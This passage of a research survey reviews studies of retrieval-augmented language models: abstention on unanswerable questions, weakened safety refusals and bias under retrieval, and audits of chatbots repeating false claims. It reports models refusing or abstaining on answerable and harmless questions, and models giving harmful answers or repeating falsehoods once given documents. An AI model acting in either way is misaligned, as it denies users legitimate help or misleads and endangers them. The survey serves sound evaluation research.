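*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) cites a larger rise in wrong answers from the same study, from 10.2% without any text to 66.1% with insufficient text. This comparison overstates the effect of the text because the 66.1% figure excludes questions for which the search succeeded, which are probably easier.

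### Newer models

Some newer models do much better when prompted to report missing evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) used invented companies and products so that models could not answer from memory. Of 60 English questions, nearly all of which lacked the necessary document, Claude Sonnet 4 responded correctly to 96.7%, GPT-5 to 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 88.3%.

Commercial products vary more. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of them on the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 factual questions. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, which each product received three times. OpenAI's product (GPT-5.4) answered rather than declining in 22% of these trials, Google's (Gemini 3 Flash) in 98%, and CustomGPT.ai's (Claude Sonnet 4.6) in 17%. The researchers all work for CustomGPT.ai, but the test didn't obviously favour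 its product, which was the only one without an instruction to decline. All three products were right 97–98% of the time when they answered a question, so ordinary accuracy would not have shown the difference.

Smaller open models still do badly. Chen and colleagues told 12 of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions.

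Longer prompts can also lead models to make up facts about things that don't exist more often. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the rate for GLM-4.6 rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the prompt grew. The rate also rose for most of the other models tested, but for Qwen3-Next-80B it fell from 40.9% to 15.2%.

### When retrieval causes too much abstention

Retrieval can also make a model withhold answers it knows. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified the questions that Qwen-2.5-7B could usually answer unaided. The model never abstained on these without passages, but it abstained on 35.5% of them when given ten passages that were on topic but useless. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it again never abstained. A better retriever should therefore reduce this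 problem, because it finds a useful passage more often.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on what the system is for. If an owner wants answers only from the company's documents, the model was right to abstain. That is the view of do Rosario and colleagues, who count every answer to their 18 questions as a violation, even though 33 of the 53 answers from Google's product were correct. Zhou and colleagues count abstention as the error, so a change that improves a system's score on one of these tests could lower its score on the other.

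Abstaining when the documents contain the answer is a fault on either view. Claude Sonnet 4, the most cautious model in *LIT-RAGBench*, abstained on 37% of the 54 answerable English questions, compared with 9% for GPT-5. CustomGPT.ai's product declined about 10% of the questions whose answers were in its documents. Its search may have missed the document in some of those cases, but in pilot runs a third of its failures were abstentions when the retrieved text contained the answer.

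For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) edited questions and documents to introduce flaws such as contradictions or missing facts. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the cases where it should have abstained, but it also abstained on more than 60% of the answerable ones. Many of the answerable cases contained a minor flaw that a careful reader could resolve, so GPT-4o probably abstains less often on ordinary questions.

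None of the models tested scored above 80% on both answering and abstaining. The best scores for correct abstention were 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. An abstention counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason for it, so these scores understate how often models abstained.

### Why models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text makes a model more confident. Related passages often contain something that looks like an answer, as the experiments with distracting passages showed. The Atlantis example fits this explanation, as do the low abstention rates when every document seemed to offer an answer. But related passages made Qwen-2.5-7B abstain more, which does not fit. The effect probably depends on the model, the instructions and whether the passages contain a tempting wrong answer.

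Another possible cause is training that rewards only correct answers. If a wrong answer and an abstention both get no reward, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B this way. It abstained on 1.2% of questions and gave wrong answers to about 44%.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but still fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that some failures come from what training rewards, not from an inability to recognise that a problem is unsolvable.

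But training can't fully explain the results of Xie and colleagues, because they compared the same trained model with and without search. Training could still be part of the explanation if models learned from it that a search should end in an answer, but none of these studies tests that directly.

### How far the remedies work

The cheapest remedy is a better prompt. Xie and colleagues tried three versions with the six models that had searched the different sources.

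| Six models | Correct answers (%) | Correct abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.8 | 52.5 |
| Search, ordinary prompt | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| Search, told the question may be unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 |
| Search, also given worked examples | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| Search, after a check of whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 |

A short instruction raised abstention by more than search had lowered it, but reduced accuracy by 1.5 points. The same instruction would probably have made the models without search abstain more too. The worked examples may look better here than they would in practice, because they resemble the test questions. One asks who will be president of the United States in 2050.

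*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that instructing small models to abstain did not work when someone had replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A check for sufficient context would have the same weakness, because the altered passage still supports an answer.

Training a model to abstain at the right times is difficult. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. On MuSiQue, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Zhou and colleagues tried R-tuning, which teaches a model to abstain on questions it can't answer unaided. When given ten useless passages, Qwen-2.5-7B then abstained on 67.8% of the questions whose answers it knew, up from 35.5%.

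Rewarding abstention directly can instead make an agent abstain too often. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch and gave it 1 point for a correct answer and 0.05 for abstaining, it learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions. They then made the reward depend on the question.

1. They estimate the probability *p* that the model answers the question correctly, using a version that never abstains.
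2. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − *p*^γ. The constant γ controls how strongly training encourages the model to try.
3. During training, they lower the reward if the model abstains more often than expected and raise it if the model abstains less often.

With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, the basic reward favours abstaining only when the chance of a correct answer is below about 25%. Training with this reward cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 28% in an agent that had first learned from worked examples, while correct answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. Chen and colleagues object that rewards based on outcomes teach a model which questions it can answer, not whether the passages support an answer. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model.

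Another approach is to judge separately whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Abstaining whenever they don't would withhold some correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence. The system's owner can then choose how cautious it should be. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on the questions the system chose to answer by up to about 10%, although it made no difference for one model on MuSiQue.

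Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a faster check that runs before the generator. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given sufficient and insufficient versions of the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher in 83.7% of cases, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model asked to judge sufficiency. On the hardest of the six datasets, RINSE's figure fell to 68.4%. The system's owner would still have to choose the score below which the system abstains or searches again.

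Changing how testers score answers would also help. For example, do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer. A system with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. Google's product had higher ordinary accuracy than OpenAI's (96.8% against 94.8%), but OpenAI's scored higher with the penalty (0.86 against 0.79). Much of that lead comes from penalising correct answers that the documents don't support. If those counted as correct, OpenAI's product would score about 0.87 and Google's about 0.85.

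## Comparisons with and without retrieval: refusals, bias and harmful answers

Xie and colleagues found that search made most models slightly less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Retrieval can have a larger effect on refusals of harmful requests.

### Five models with and without retrieval

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested each of five models without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with open web search. Four were open models with 3B to 7B parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 5.

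Retrieval improved the factual answers of LLaMA 3.2 (3B), the only model in this part of the study. Its score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia articles and from 3.30 to 3.68 on questions about web pages.

Yu and colleagues then ran two tests of harmful requests, XSTest and SafeArena, and two tests of social bias, BBQ and part of AIR-Bench. All five models refused less often with retrieval on all four tests, although a few drops were within the margin of error. The table shows some results with 95% confidence intervals. Higher scores mean less stereotyping or safer answers.

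| Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, GPT-4o-mini on BBQ (%) | 91 ± 4 | 84 ± 5 | 79 ± 6 |
| Refusals, LLaMA 3.2 on XSTest (%) | 98 ± 2 | 86 ± 5 | 88 ± 5 |
| Bias score, GPT-4o-mini on BBQ | 4.28 ± 0.14 | 3.54 ± 0.19 | 3.37 ± 0.21 |
| Bias score, Gemma 3 4B on BBQ | 4.83 ± 0.08 | 2.22 ± 0.21 | 2.88 ± 0.20 |
| Safety score, LLaMA 3.2 on XSTest | 4.96 ± 0.06 | 4.81 ± 0.19 | 4.88 ± 0.12 |

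A model can refuse fewer requests without giving more harmful answers. LLaMA's refusal rate on XSTest fell by 12 points when it retrieved from Wikipedia, but its safety score hardly changed, so most of the extra answers were probably harmless.

To measure bias, Yu and colleagues shortened the BBQ questions to direct comparisons, such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries, and gave higher scores to answers that avoid or challenge the stereotype. A system that looks up employment statistics and reports them accurately could therefore score poorly.

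The open web was not consistently worse than Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe the harm as growing with broader access. With the same agent software, the web version had the lower bias score in only five of ten comparisons. They also say that aligned models with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" copies, which have been deliberately modified to remove refusals. That is true mainly on the bias tests. On harmful requests, only Mistral with web search had a lower safety score than its uncensored copy, and the difference was slight.

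Retrieval had no measurable effect on harmless requests. On 250 of these, LLaMA's safety score was 4.39 without retrieval and 4.45 with web search.

Instructing the models to consider safety before searching and again before answering helped LLaMA more than Gemma. On BBQ with Wikipedia, the instructions raised LLaMA's refusal rate from 50% to 78%, close to its 80% without retrieval. Gemma's rate rose only from 52% to 63%, well below its 96% without retrieval.

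### Better retrieval in the same agent

To test whether improving the retrieval also changes behaviour, Yu and colleagues built three Wikipedia agents on LLaMA 3.2.

1. The simplest agent searched once and read one document.
2. The second searched in up to four rounds and retrieved ten documents each time.
3. The third did the same with search queries that an optimisation program had improved.

The second agent's recall was 16.8% and the third's was 49.7% on HoVer, a set of factual claims that each require evidence from several documents.

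This near-tripling of recall did not make the agent less safe. The third agent's refusal, bias and safety scores were often slightly better than the second's, though still worse than those of the model without retrieval. Most of the decline had already appeared in the simplest agent, which read a single document. The result supports the claim that adding retrieval changes behaviour, but counts against the claim that better retrieval makes it worse.

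This is still only one experiment on one 3B model. The recall figures come from HoVer, not the harmful requests, so Yu and colleagues don't show that the third agent found better documents for those requests.

The type of retrieval may also matter. LLaMA refused 82% of SafeArena's harmful tasks without retrieval, 65% with the ordinary Wikipedia agent and 36% with an embedding search of Wikipedia. The two retrieval systems used different agent software, so the retriever may not explain the gap between them.

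### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, used a simpler setup in which the model did not decide when to search. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. An LLM judge, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Eight of the models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the unsafe share rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

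Dangerous documents explain only part of the increase. Two LLM judges classified 94.7% of the retrieved sets as containing no harmful answer to the question. The table separates these from the sets with at least one unsafe document.

| Unsafe answers (%) | No retrieval | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
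| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Answers were far more likely to be unsafe when the retrieved documents were unsafe, but such documents were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. The true share may be somewhat lower, because a document counted as unsafe only if both judges agreed that it was, which may have left some harmful text in the "safe" group.

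An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. Telling it that it could also use its own knowledge barely changed the share of unsafe answers.

Gemma-7B looks safe in the table partly because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it declined to answer 22.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% for Llama-3-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of a safe system because it had the highest accuracy on those questions and still gave very few unsafe answers.

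An and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, found that a single document was enough to change the models' behaviour. Adding more documents tended to make the models in An's study less safe, while Yu and colleagues found only small further declines.

Some answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe might be acceptable in a specialised product. The risk categories include unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, and An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes may not be a violation.

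### The harmful answer, related text and random text

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no documents, a set that contained the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models correctly gave the harmful information.

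| Harmful questions answered correctly (%) | No documents | With the answer | Related | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Three LLM judges separately assessed whether the responses were harmful. The rates of harmful responses were lower than those in the table, but every model was again most harmful when it had the answer and least harmful with random documents. With related documents, three models were about as safe as they were with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen was clearly less safe.

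The results with random documents are evidence against the idea that retrieved text makes a model unsafe merely by being present. However, a model given random documents can also decline simply because they don't contain the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these responses separately from refusals on safety grounds and found that they became more common as the documents became less relevant. A system that declines for this reason may comply once someone adds the missing document. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, likewise found that refusals were weaker when the retrieved text was relevant to the request.

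The weak effect of related documents seems to conflict with the results of An and colleagues, who found many unsafe answers even when the retrieved documents were safe. The type of question may explain much of the difference. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a language model wrote each question from a particular Wikipedia article, so a model tested without that article could often respond that the information was missing. More general requests are easier to answer from training. The two studies also used different models.

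The large effect of documents that contain the answer suggests that a better retriever could lead to more harmful answers with some collections. Suppose the collection contains an answer to every harmful question, and a retriever that misses it returns related documents. If the retriever finds 60% of the answers, Gemma would give harmful information in about 48% of cases (0.60 × 74.9 + 0.40 × 8.7). If it finds 70%, Gemma would do so in about 55%. Gemma would give harmful information less often than it does without documents only if the retriever found fewer than about 26% of the answers.

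This is compatible with the recall experiment by Yu and colleagues. If Wikipedia contains few answers to the requests they used, a better search can find little harmful material there. A company whose files include hazardous procedures or details of security weaknesses has more reason to worry about upgrading its search.

The judges' verdicts are less certain than the figures for correct answers. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The overall pattern was similar whichever judge Indira Saravanan and Fraser used.

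### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse too often. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with three, five or seven documents, some of which contained harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of these questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

The Llama model that the researchers examined in detail refused few harmless questions when given only harmless documents. Refusals rose steeply as the share of harmful documents increased, and were most common on questions about chemistry, medicine and law. The researchers deliberately included harmful text in most of the prompts, so the 53.4% refusal rate is not an estimate of how often a deployed system would refuse harmless questions.

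Maskey and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting the model's internal activity during generation towards patterns seen when it answered harmless questions normally. Llama's rate fell to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero.

The same harmful document can make one model comply with a dangerous request and make another refuse a harmless one. A refusal rate that combines both kinds of request could stay constant while both errors become more common.

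### Social bias

Retrieval doesn't always make answers more biased. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) tested 16 models with collections of sentences that expressed stereotypes, sentences that reversed them, or a mixture of both. They used BBQ questions in their original form, each with a short scenario. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the question asks who was the secretary. The scenario doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown".

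The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones. If a model answers 100 questions with 15 stereotyped answers, 5 reversed ones and 80 "unknown" answers, its score is 10. A score of zero means no overall lean.

| Gender bias score | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Mixed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
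| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

For these three models, only the increases with stereotyped sentences were clearly larger than chance variation. The effect was much weaker when the scenario contained enough information to answer the question. Tests in Chinese and Japanese gave broadly similar results, although most of the sentences were machine-translated from English.

Zhang and colleagues also compared three retrievers on the mixed collection. BM25 returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences (46%), but GPT-3.5's bias score was highest with it, at 17.4. Contriever, an embedding retriever, returned the largest share (59%), and GPT-3.5 scored 9.8 with it. Ranking the retrievers by their share of stereotyped sentences would therefore have given the wrong order for GPT-3.5's bias.

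Prompting for unbiased answers did little to offset the stereotyped sentences. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text as a neutral summary worked better, reducing GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 6.4.

Retrieval from more ordinary documents can reduce bias. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama-3-8B passages from Wikipedia or a large collection of web pages. Its overall bias score, where lower is better, fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and to 2.31 with the web pages. Nine of the ten types of bias declined, while socioeconomic bias rose. Parihar and Cheng suggest that the varied text diluted the model's stereotypes.

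The benefit disappeared when Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step. It then scored 2.77 without retrieval, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with the web pages. They attribute the increase to reasoning, but reasoning alone hardly changed the score. The combination of reasoning and retrieval seems to have raised it, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Why retrieval might weaken refusals

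Yu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Retrieved text may change how the model interprets its task, so that it summarises information instead of judging whether the request is acceptable. Instructions to search and answer may also conflict with instructions to be safe. An and colleagues' explanation is close to the first. They suspect that safety training mostly uses requests without documents and doesn't carry over well to summarising.

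*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) indirectly supports the first explanation, though the user supplied the text and no retriever was involved. It found that models can recognise harmful text but often complete a task on it without checking whether it is harmful. Explicitly requesting a safety check reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 100% to 27.7%.

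Yu and colleagues restored some refusals by adding safety instructions, but either explanation could account for that. In their comparison, the systems with retrieval also had extra instructions and agent software, so some of the effect may not come from the retrieved documents.

Neither explanation covers all the results. Random documents did not weaken refusals, so a prompt to answer from documents is not enough to weaken them. The documents' content clearly matters, and a harmful answer in the text has the largest effect. Qwen's results suggest that documents on a related topic can also lead a model to give harmful information from its training, but the other models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* showed little or no such effect.

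### Larger and newer models

Retrieval reduces refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma with and without retrieval from Wikipedia. On XSTest, retrieval lowered the refusal rate by 31 points for the 1B model and by 6 points for the 27B model. On SafeArena, the drops were 58 and 21 points. Yu and colleagues emphasise that retrieval lowered refusal rates at every size.

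Retrieval affects some commercial models more than others. In tests by An and colleagues, it hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet but roughly tripled GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers, even with safe documents. In one comparison by Nawal and colleagues, relevant pages raised the average harmfulness score on a five-point scale by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models and by 0.45 on average for eight open models.

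None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. Most of the evidence also relies on English questions and LLM judges.

*COMPASS* (2026) found that ordinary retrieval, a basic search agent and the search-trained model Search-R1 were all more useful but much less safe than models without search. Training can remove much of this problem, at least in small models. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained 3B and 7B search agents with rewards for both good answers and safety, including a penalty for unsafe search queries. These agents produced more than 90% fewer harmful outputs than agents trained only to be useful, and were about as accurate on ordinary questions.

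## Audits of public AI assistants that gained web search

In the experiments, the same models answered the same questions with and without search. In 2024 and 2025, the makers of public chatbots added web search to their products, and outside groups tested the products before and after. These audits cover the assistants people use, but the makers also changed much else between tests.

### NewsGuard's comparison of two Augusts

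NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. NewsGuard describes this as a "structural tradeoff" in which the chatbots, as they gained web search, stopped declining to answer and began drawing on unreliable sources.

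The August 2025 audit used ten false claims, according to Euronews (2025). NewsGuard (2024) says it tests each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot and 300 responses in all. A response counts as a debunk if it refutes the claim, as a non-response if it offers only a generic statement, and as false if it repeats the claim, even if it also urges caution.

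One of the claims in August 2025, made up by a Russian influence operation, was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact.

False claims nearly doubled, but correct debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false claims rose by 17 and debunks by 14. NewsGuard (2025) itself notes that the combined rate of false claims and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%.

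Among the answers the chatbots gave, the false share rose from 26% (18/(18 + 51)) to 35%, an increase of about a third. This doesn't prove that the chatbots became worse at prompts they had already been answering, because in 2024 they might have been declining the hardest ones. If the prompts had been the same in both years and the earlier answers had not changed, 55% of the new answers (17 of 31) would have been false.

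Whether users gained depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a debunk scores 1 point, a non-response 0 and a false answer −*w*, the change is 14 − 17*w* per 100 responses, which is positive only if *w* is below about 0.82. The 2024 results are therefore better if a repeated falsehood does as much harm as a debunk does good. The "malign actor" prompts strengthen that case, because refusing to help with propaganda is arguably a good response, but NewsGuard counts a generic refusal as a failure.

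### Other months and individual products

NewsGuard chose new claims for each monthly audit, so some months were harder than others. The table combines the two Augusts with eight other months, including September, October and November 2024 and April 2025. The last column leaves out non-responses.

| Month | False (%) | Non-response (%) | Debunk (%) | False share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
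| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 41 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 26 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 62 | 23 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 54 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 56 | 32 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 58 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 58 | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |

Comparing July 2024 with July 2025 would have produced the opposite headline, because false claims fell from 30% to 20%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July 2025 was an easier month because it had less breaking news. August 2024 had one of the two lowest rates of false claims in the table. The decline in non-responses is much better established, since it continued with only small interruptions. The share of answers that were false shows no such clear trend and was between 31% and 35% in six of the ten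 months.

The audits from March to July 2025 also included an eleventh chatbot, DeepSeek. NewsGuard's later audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses, which is within the earlier range.

Results also varied widely around the average. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot received 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% represents three responses. Because each claim appears in three prompts, one claim can change a chatbot's score by ten percentage points.

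Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but gave 14 false responses a year later, more than a quarter of the increase in total false responses from 54 to 105. Gaining search can't explain its decline, because Perplexity was already built around web search in 2024. Claude's rate did not change over the year, nor did the 37% rate of Mistral's Le Chat.

### What changed besides search

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* notes that the makers added web access and changed their chatbots to answer more prompts. Either change could have reduced non-responses. Search alone probably did not cause the whole 31-point drop. In controlled tests by Xie and colleagues, it lowered abstention by only seven points, although those tests used unanswerable questions instead of false claims. The makers also replaced their language models, and new material appeared on the web.

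NewsGuard didn't score what the chatbots' searches returned, so its audits can't show whether retrieval became better or worse. They do include cases in which a good search would have misled a chatbot. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, describe a false report from June 2025 that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Six of 11 chatbots repeated it. The *Telegraph* and News.com.au, which NewsGuard scores 75 and 100 out of 100 for reliability, had both carried the story, so a search limited to reputable sites could still have returned it.

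A search can also return a propaganda site because nobody else has written about the topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025. Of the 416 responses collected, 34 cited the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, almost always in reply to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Those pages would have scored well on the usual relevance measures. The researchers call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids" and consider them a more likely cause of the citations than deliberate manipulation of the models.

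The same study raises doubts about how far NewsGuard's figures generalise. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. In the study, only 5% of responses supported such claims. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

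The two results do not directly contradict each other, because only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Timing may also matter. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that repeating a test later will probably give different results, because fact-checks will have appeared and the makers will have updated their products.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it licenses its list of false claims and its reliability ratings to AI companies as a way to make chatbots more trustworthy. This is a reason to want independent replications, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's figures wrong.

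### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. Unlike the earlier NewsGuard audits, it compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. The testers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with internet access and to four search engines.

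In one case, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. Every chatbot that was asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, a leading question, rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, a response had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. A response that met only some of these conditions counted as "muddled". Meta AI, for instance, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers overstaying in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

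To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR used a more lenient standard and counted only complete failures to challenge the narrative. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result comes from a small sample.

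Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. Rare questions make the test a weaker measure of everyday use, but they don't affect the comparison between chatbots and search engines, since both received the same questions.

The two tests differ too much for this result to show that chatbots have improved since August 2025, when they debunked 65% of claims. NPR and NewsGuard left out the "malign actor" prompts and used only state-backed narratives, some of them seven months old, which gave fact-checkers time to respond. They also tested fewer products, leaving out Pi and Perplexity, which had the highest published rates of repeating false claims in 2025. Five of NPR's six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Claude) had together debunked about 71% of the claims in August 2025, so the choice of products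 alone could account for much of the difference.

The test can't isolate the effect of search either, because no chatbot ran without it. NPR did find that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in responses that failed to debunk a narrative. Those sources may have misled it, or the narratives that were harder to debunk may have had little reliable coverage.

### Audits by journalists

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could find news articles that ordinary search finds easily. Researchers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers, choosing passages for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. They then asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

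The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly and rarely expressed uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism reports error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. According to TechSpot, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered slightly more queries correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, which can happen when a tool declines to answer less often.

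The tools' own searches may not have found the articles, even though Google could. Some of the publishers block AI companies' crawlers, for example. The Tow Center's test therefore can't distinguish failed searches from misused results, although a tool that found nothing should have said so. The test also had no earlier results for comparison.

The BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025, when it joined a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). BBC journalists graded 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, although ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

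Refusals also fell, from 13 to one, but the answers didn't get worse overall, unlike in NewsGuard's comparison of the two Augusts. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 early refusals, and the BBC switched from mostly paid versions to free ones between rounds, so this comparison doesn't isolate a cause either.

Quality was still poor across the full study, which involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Of 2,709 responses, 45% had a significant problem, most often with sourcing. In late May 2025, Copilot wrongly told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, even though the same response said he had died on April 21.

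In a newer audit, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This audit also covered only one point in time.

### Upgrades to a deployed product

No public audit or incident report appears to give both retrieval scores and answer scores from before and after a search or index upgrade to a deployed product. *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, only summarises the NewsGuard audit.

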